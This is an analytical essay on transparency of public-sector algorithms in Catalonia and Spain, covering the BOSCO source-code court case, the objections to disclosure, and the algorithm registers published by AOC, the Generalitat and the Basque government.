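Companies that sell algorithms argue that disclosure would let competitors copy them, but secrecy makes discrimination harder to prove. In Ara (2017), the lawyer Pere Vidal explained that a complainant needs an expert report showing that the algorithm uses a forbidden criterion, which is hard to obtain. Another expert in the article thought that only an intermediary authority could reconcile industrial secrecy with transparency. López de Mántaras's neutral body would do this, since its inspectors could examine the code in confidence and publish only their conclusions.

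Ramió went further, telling Peiró that the administration should make public even the algorithms it buys from companies. He thought experts and lawyers should be able to review the system and how its makers had trained it, though not everyone had to know the formula. He also worried that private firms were bringing algorithms into government, and asked how an administration that depended on them could be transparent. The best time to deal with this is before signing the contract, when the administration can still choose a supplier that accepts audits. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold error rates, because knowing that a program wrongly refuses 20 per cent of one group does not enable a competitor to copy it.

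The main Spanish test of the secrecy argument involved BOSCO, a government-controlled program that checks whether households qualify for the *bono social*, a subsidy for electricity bills. Electricity companies use it to process applications. According to CCCB Lab, many families complained that they had been turned down despite meeting the requirements. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, used Spain's transparency law to request information about the program's design and its source code. Its director, David Cabo, argued that the public could not supervise the authorities without knowing how such programs worked. The government refused to hand over the code, and Civio went to court.

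Two lower courts sided with the government. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and recognised Civio's right to the source code. The judges accepted that intellectual property and security can limit access to public information, but found that neither justified withholding the code. They considered transparency especially important where automated systems decide on social rights, because citizens need to be able to check that a program applies the law correctly.

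The ruling is a strong precedent for people who request the code of similar programs, but it does not oblige every administration to publish its code. The court said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, so authorities and judges still have to weigh competing interests in each case. A private supplier with a product to protect might have a better argument for secrecy than the government had. Civio also waited about seven years after its 2018 request, which is far too long for a family that needs help with its electricity bill.

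Source code is also more useful for some systems than for others. BOSCO applies eligibility rules, which a programmer can compare with the regulations. In a machine learning system, decisions depend largely on numbers the model learned from its training data, and the code alone may reveal little about them. Even for BOSCO, the code would not show how often the records it consults are wrong or whether the errors harm some groups more than others.

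### Security, gaming and cost

Attackers could study published code for weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for a system that holds sensitive data, but the weaknesses exist whether or not the code is public, and outside reviewers may find them before an attacker does. If the danger is serious, an administration can show the code to auditors under controlled conditions and still tell the public what the system is for and how often it makes mistakes. It never needs to publish the personal data.

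Gaming is a different problem, in which people change their answers or behaviour to get a better result. The objection is weak for benefits, because the law already sets out who is entitled, and an applicant who learns the rules and supplies the right document is doing what the administration should want. CCCB Lab describes a proposal by the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter that would tell people even more. Someone refused a mortgage could ask whether an extra 10,000 euros a year would have changed the answer. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh cautions that such explanations can be biased too.

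The objection to disclosure is stronger for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs would show fraudsters what to avoid. ACM's 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency accepted that concerns about gaming and trade secrets could justify giving access only to qualified and authorised people. This would keep the warning signs secret while still allowing an audit. Innocent people flagged by the system would still need a way to contest the result. APDCAT makes this point about credit card fraud, where it says detection systems produce a very high share of false alarms.

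The re-examined files in the invented example suggest that cost is the hardest objection to dismiss. López de Mántaras conceded to Peiró that certification would be expensive for the administration, but noted that Spain manages to inspect its cars regularly. He would certify only algorithms whose automated decisions could seriously harm people. This is a sensible way to limit the cost, as long as certification also covers tools like RisCanvi, where an official formally makes the decision.

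Josep Domingo, a computer scientist at Rovira i Virgili University, warned that explaining automated decisions by hand would not work on a large scale, because technicians would have to reconstruct what the machine had done each time someone challenged a decision. Administrations can avoid much of that work by choosing a simpler system at the start, as the Catalan employment service did for its training grants.

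## Algorithm inventories and registers in Catalonia since 2020

Since Peiró's survey, outsiders have compiled further inventories of algorithms in Catalan public administration, and administrations have begun to publish their own registers. The largest official register described here, the Generalitat's, dates from November 2025 and listed 31 systems when the Open Administration Consortium (AOC) reported its launch. People can now look up what these systems are for and what data they use, but it is still hard to find out how often they make mistakes or whether anyone has audited them.

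### Inventories by outsiders

Jiménez Arandia's *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (2023) is the Spanish edition of a 94-page book that the Generalitat also published in Catalan and English. In *Open Gov Week 2023*, Gomez Sanchez (2023) announced a public presentation in Barcelona on 22 March about the transparency, explainability and replicability of the automated decision systems that administrations already have. Replicability means someone can run a decision again and get the same result.

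Jiménez Arandia has investigated public and private uses of AI with Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. But the Generalitat published this book in its open government series, and one of its directorates helped to organise the launch. The book is therefore not external scrutiny, unlike Eticas's audit of RisCanvi.

*Radar of algorithms and automated decision-making processes*, by Adán González, Álvarez and Costas (2024), is a better source for a count of systems in use. They carried out the study for the Taula d'entitats del Tercer Sector Social, a platform of Catalan non-profit organisations, which wanted to map all the AI and automated decision systems that Catalan administrations were using in the social sphere. They found 12, in four administrations, and wrote a factsheet on each.

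The Radar covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning. Besides the code, its definition of a system includes the original diagnosis of the problem, the data, who developed the system and how the administration put it into practice. This is a good approach for social services, where a program can work as its designers intended and still address the wrong problem.

The 12 systems vary greatly in how much they could affect someone. They include a rules engine for social benefits, a program that identifies needs for social intervention, and RisCanvi, but also chat systems and a tool that transcribes reports at Barcelona's social emergency centre. Another system identifies the "demand, problem and response" in a case. It is probably the program that Peiró described, or its successor, because Barcelona's social workers recorded the same three things in that program.

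The Radar looked for every system in one field, whereas Peiró collected examples from many, so the difference between the Radar's 12 systems and the eight that Peiró's survey describes as in use is not evidence that automation had grown. For the same reason, the Radar's claim to be the first repository of such systems in the Catalan social sphere is fair.

Three of the 12 factsheets cover AOC's systems, and they take up 14 of the 30 pages. AOC's chatbots get four pages, while RisCanvi, which can affect how long someone stays in prison, gets three. AOC had published its own description of the chatbots in May 2023, and its reports on the other two systems followed in February 2024, weeks after the Radar came out, so AOC probably had material ready to share. Outsiders can choose what to look for, but they still learn most about the administrations that keep good records.

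*Qui hi ha darrere de la intel·ligència artificial a Catalunya?*, by the Human Rights Institute of Catalonia (IDHC), surveys the diversity of people who work in AI. One chapter covers where the Generalitat uses AI and who supplies it. Knowing the supplier is useful because an administration that buys a system may know much less about it than the supplier does.

### The Generalitat's 2021 proposal

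A year after APDCAT's report, the Generalitat de Catalunya was considering controls that went well beyond a public list of algorithms. Its *Algorithm Ethics Framework* (2021), a dossier for a workshop held on 19 January of that year, presents 11 elements as parts of a building. The basement has staff training, caution about immature technologies, and controls in proportion to the risk. The floors above have the steps for approving an algorithm: a study of the social problem and the affected groups, a data protection assessment, the specifications for suppliers, an analysis of bias, and a formal resolution. The attic has the safeguards for algorithms already in use: a public data sheet, human oversight, and a way to question decisions.

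The data sheet would explain the problem, the data, the risks and the designers' decisions. It would also include the results of the bias analysis and of "global explicability" techniques, which estimate how much weight each factor carries across all of an algorithm's decisions. A prisoner's lawyer could have used this information in 2021, when nobody outside the justice department knew RisCanvi's weights.

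The dossier also gives evidence on human oversight from Poland, where an algorithm scored unemployed people and proposed courses or other help, and a public employee made the final decision. Employees questioned only 1 per cent of the proposals because they lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction or trusted the system to be objective. The Polish government had to suspend the algorithm. This is a good reason to publish how often Catalan officials overrule a program, though they may behave differently from Polish employees.

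At this stage the framework was still an incomplete proposal. The Generalitat asked workshop participants who should analyse bias, whether data sheets should include source code, and where people should take their objections. The choice of who analyses bias matters because a team's analysis of its own system is weaker evidence than an independent auditor's. AOC later dated the resulting proposal to May 2021.

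### AOC's reports

AOC was the first of these bodies to put descriptions of its own systems online. In 2023, it proposed a card for each AI algorithm in its services, starting with its chatbots. Each card would first explain the algorithm's purpose and how it worked, then give technical details. It would also cover known risks and biases, what AOC had done about them, and where people could appeal against a decision. Readers could send in comments.

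AOC chose this format after studying the law and other registers. It concluded that European and Spanish law required various kinds of information about automated decisions but did not prescribe a standard format. Spanish public bodies must publish a list of their automated administrative actions and describe how each one works. The legal definition covers only actions in which no public employee directly intervenes, so an administration can comply fully and still leave out a risk score that an official consults before deciding.

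By late 2026 AOC had published four reports. The first, on the original chatbots, came out in May 2023. Two more followed in February 2024, one on video identification and one on the automation of energy poverty reports. The fourth, on chatbots with generative AI, came out in November 2024. The energy poverty program contains no AI, but AOC included it because it can directly affect vulnerable people.

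That was a sensible decision, because conventional software can do serious harm and a register limited to AI would leave it out. In *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir los algoritmos públicos?*, a Valencian guide to setting up registers, Calabuig, Cotino and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of people who ran local branches being wrongly convicted.

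AOC's method for managing risks originally had three steps: identify the rights and interests that need protection, work out what could go wrong, and choose measures to prevent it. AOC is now adding a fourth step, checking that the measures work. It says there should be evidence of this, such as test results, error measurements or incident records, and that it is not enough to state that a human supervises the system or that tests have taken place.

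A new template, dated 29 October 2026, reflects this. It has a short layer for the public and a longer one that documents the legal, technical and organisational details. The fields include the system's limitations, human supervision, complaint channels, remaining risks and any evidence that the safeguards work. The template is promising, but the four reports first appeared under earlier versions, and AOC was still revising its risk method when it published the new template. Its value will depend mainly on whether future reports include actual error rates.

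### The Generalitat's register

The Generalitat took longer. According to AOC, the Generalitat's AI Commission set up working groups to write a risk guide and define the register's contents. The commission includes AOC, all the departments, the Cybersecurity Agency and the government's technology centre. By October 2024 the Generalitat had decided who would fill in the register. Under its *Guia per executar projectes d'Analítica Avançada i IA* (2024), the head of the unit responsible for a system completes the fields and attaches the documents. A central register manager validates new entries and changes, and reviews the information periodically.

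Under the guide, the unit should create the entry while it is still defining the problem, before anyone prepares data or builds a model, and keep updating it. This is better than writing a description after launch, when the staff who made the early choices may have left. Before deployment, the register manager makes a final check that the information is complete, but the guide does not require the manager to repeat any tests, so the public depends on the unit's account of its own system.

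According to AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*, the register covers AI systems, as well as deterministic (fixed-rule) algorithms that significantly affect administrative decisions and people's rights. It includes systems that the Generalitat builds, buys or receives from outside bodies, with priority for those that directly affect citizens and their fundamental rights. Each entry describes the system's purpose, operation, data and potential risks.

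AOC has three entries in the register. One is for the generative AI chatbots that answer questions about its digital services, such as electronic notifications and invoices. Another is for the video system that biometrically checks people's identity when they register remotely for idCAT Mòbil, a login that Catalan administrations accept.

The third covers energy poverty. A 2015 Catalan law protects vulnerable households from losing their energy supply and provides for municipal reports on whether a household is vulnerable. AOC's program generates these reports automatically. It takes data from the municipalities' social services systems and from Via Oberta, a service through which administrations exchange records. AOC classes the program as robotic process automation, meaning software that carries out routine steps a clerk would otherwise do by hand.

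A resident can learn from this what the program does and where its information comes from. She would also need to know how often the records are out of date, and who corrects a mistaken report and how quickly. Like BOSCO, the program for electricity subsidies, it can follow its rules and still give a wrong result if the records are wrong.

AOC had to shorten its own reports for the register to fit the Generalitat's standard format, which also serves as the administration's internal technology inventory. The table compares the contents of an entry in the 2021 proposal, AOC's latest template and the register.

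| Document | Information about the system | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generalitat's proposed data sheet, 2021 | Problem, risks, design decisions, data | Results of bias analysis and explicability techniques |
| AOC's template, October 2026 | Purpose, data, operation, limitations, human supervision, legal classification, risks, complaint channels | Available evidence that safeguards work |
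| Generalitat's register, as AOC described it in 2025 | Purpose, operation, data, potential risks | None mentioned |

The 2021 proposal would have made the results of bias analysis a standard part of every sheet. AOC does not mention these results in its account of the register, though a unit could attach an audit or mention one in its description of the risks.

The Generalitat has since announced another register with a similar name. In September 2026, Europa Press' *Catalunya creará un registro de sistemas de IA para anticipar su impacto* (2026) reported that President Salvador Illa's government was about to approve a register of AI systems to anticipate their effects on the labour market. This purpose differs from telling people how the administration makes decisions about them.

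### What registers leave out

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (2025) maps 83 repositories of public algorithms around the world for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. The review, which has the same Spanish title as Jiménez Arandia's book, counts lists by governments, universities, civil society groups and private organisations, so it includes both registers and outsiders' inventories.

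Peiró and Baeza-Yates describe a stricter standard that they call meaningful transparency. It depends on how much information an administration publishes and whether people can use it to judge how well the organisation or the tool performs. The four kinds of information in the Generalitat's register would not meet this standard unless the descriptions also included results. For the energy poverty program, useful results would be the number of reports it produces, the share that social workers later correct, and whether some groups are affected more than others.

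The Generalitat should already have some of these figures for newer systems, because its 2024 project guide requires project teams to evaluate a system before launch and document its performance. Publishing a summary would cost much less than a new audit, although it would still be the project team's assessment of its own work.

Systems that the Generalitat buys are likely to be harder to document. The guide lets teams that buy a finished product skip the modelling stage, where they would otherwise document how they trained the model. Perhaps only the supplier has that information in writing.

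A check of the Basque government's register suggests that these problems extend beyond Catalonia. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) found 17 systems, eight of which used technology from Microsoft or OpenAI. It found no evidence that any had been audited. The employment service profiles jobseekers, and the housing department groups applicants for subsidised homes by age, sex and income, both without measures against discrimination.

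El Salto also found that the register listed none of the systems the Basque police use to score risks and analyse recordings. Readers can see when an entry lacks an error rate, but finding an unlisted system takes a journalist, an association or an official who knows that it exists.

The Radar can help find gaps of this kind in Catalonia. AOC's chatbots, video identification and energy poverty program appear in both lists. Anyone can check where the administrations responsible for the Radar's other nine systems describe them. Some of these systems would not belong in the Generalitat's register, which covers only the Generalitat and its public sector. AOC also lists a 2023 register model from Barcelona City Council, a 2025 register from Tarragona City Council and a 2022 collection of algorithms in the Catalan health system. A resident who wants to know which algorithms affect her may have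 to search several lists.

In *Cap a la transparència algorítmica*, a study of transparency in the Generalitat, Cerrillo Martínez, Baim, Laukyte and colleagues (2024) wanted the public to know who decided to introduce a system, who designed it, what part humans play and which body supervises and audits it. Naming the auditor in each register entry would be an easy improvement. If no one has audited a system, its entry should include that fact, because readers may otherwise assume that every system in an official register has been checked.

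The Generalitat could require all this. *El dret d'accés a la informació pública, la protecció de dades*, an article on access to information and AI, argues that the Generalitat has wide powers to regulate how its own administration uses AI, and that it has taken some good first steps but still needs to make reforms.

### The reception of the 2020 report

The best evidence that APDCAT's report influenced later practice is that AOC names it among the documents it consulted for its 2023 study. AOC groups it with guidance on safe and reliable AI from bodies such as the European Commission and the OECD. It has a separate list of the registers it examined, and in 2023 it said the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers had been its main inspiration. The report therefore probably helped AOC think about the risks, but the idea of publishing a card for each algorithm came from elsewhere.

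AOC's list for the 2023 study does not by itself prove that AOC read the 2020 report in time. The list also includes the Radar, which came out in January 2024, so AOC must have added to it later. AOC most likely did read the report in time, given that Peiró had thanked AOC's director, Marga Bonmatí, among others.

The Generalitat's 2021 dossier does not cite the report, though the two cover much of the same ground. It discusses a French ban on facial recognition in schools but leaves out the Badalona school that APDCAT had investigated. It relies on an American report to discuss tools that predict crime and does not mention RisCanvi. The dossier came out a year later and may have been written with knowledge of Peiró's chapter, but nothing in the text shows this, and the dates alone are not evidence of influence.

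The Radar takes part of its definition of automated decision-making systems from AlgorithmWatch's 2019 report *Automating Society*, for which Peiró wrote the chapter on Spain. Her connection to the Radar is indirect, since the definition is AlgorithmWatch's and citing the report does not imply that the Radar drew on her chapter.

The 2020 report by the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades also circulated in universities. The ethics committee of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya keeps a copy on its website, where researchers can read it, but we cannot tell from this what they did with it.

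None of this connects Peiró or Baeza-Yates personally with the design of a register. AOC's reading list includes a self-assessment model from OEIAC, an ethics observatory that lists both of them on its advisory board, but being on the board does not mean they wrote the model. Peiró was a member of Barcelona City Council's advisory council on transparency by January 2020. She could have commented on the city's register model three years later, but there is no record that she did.
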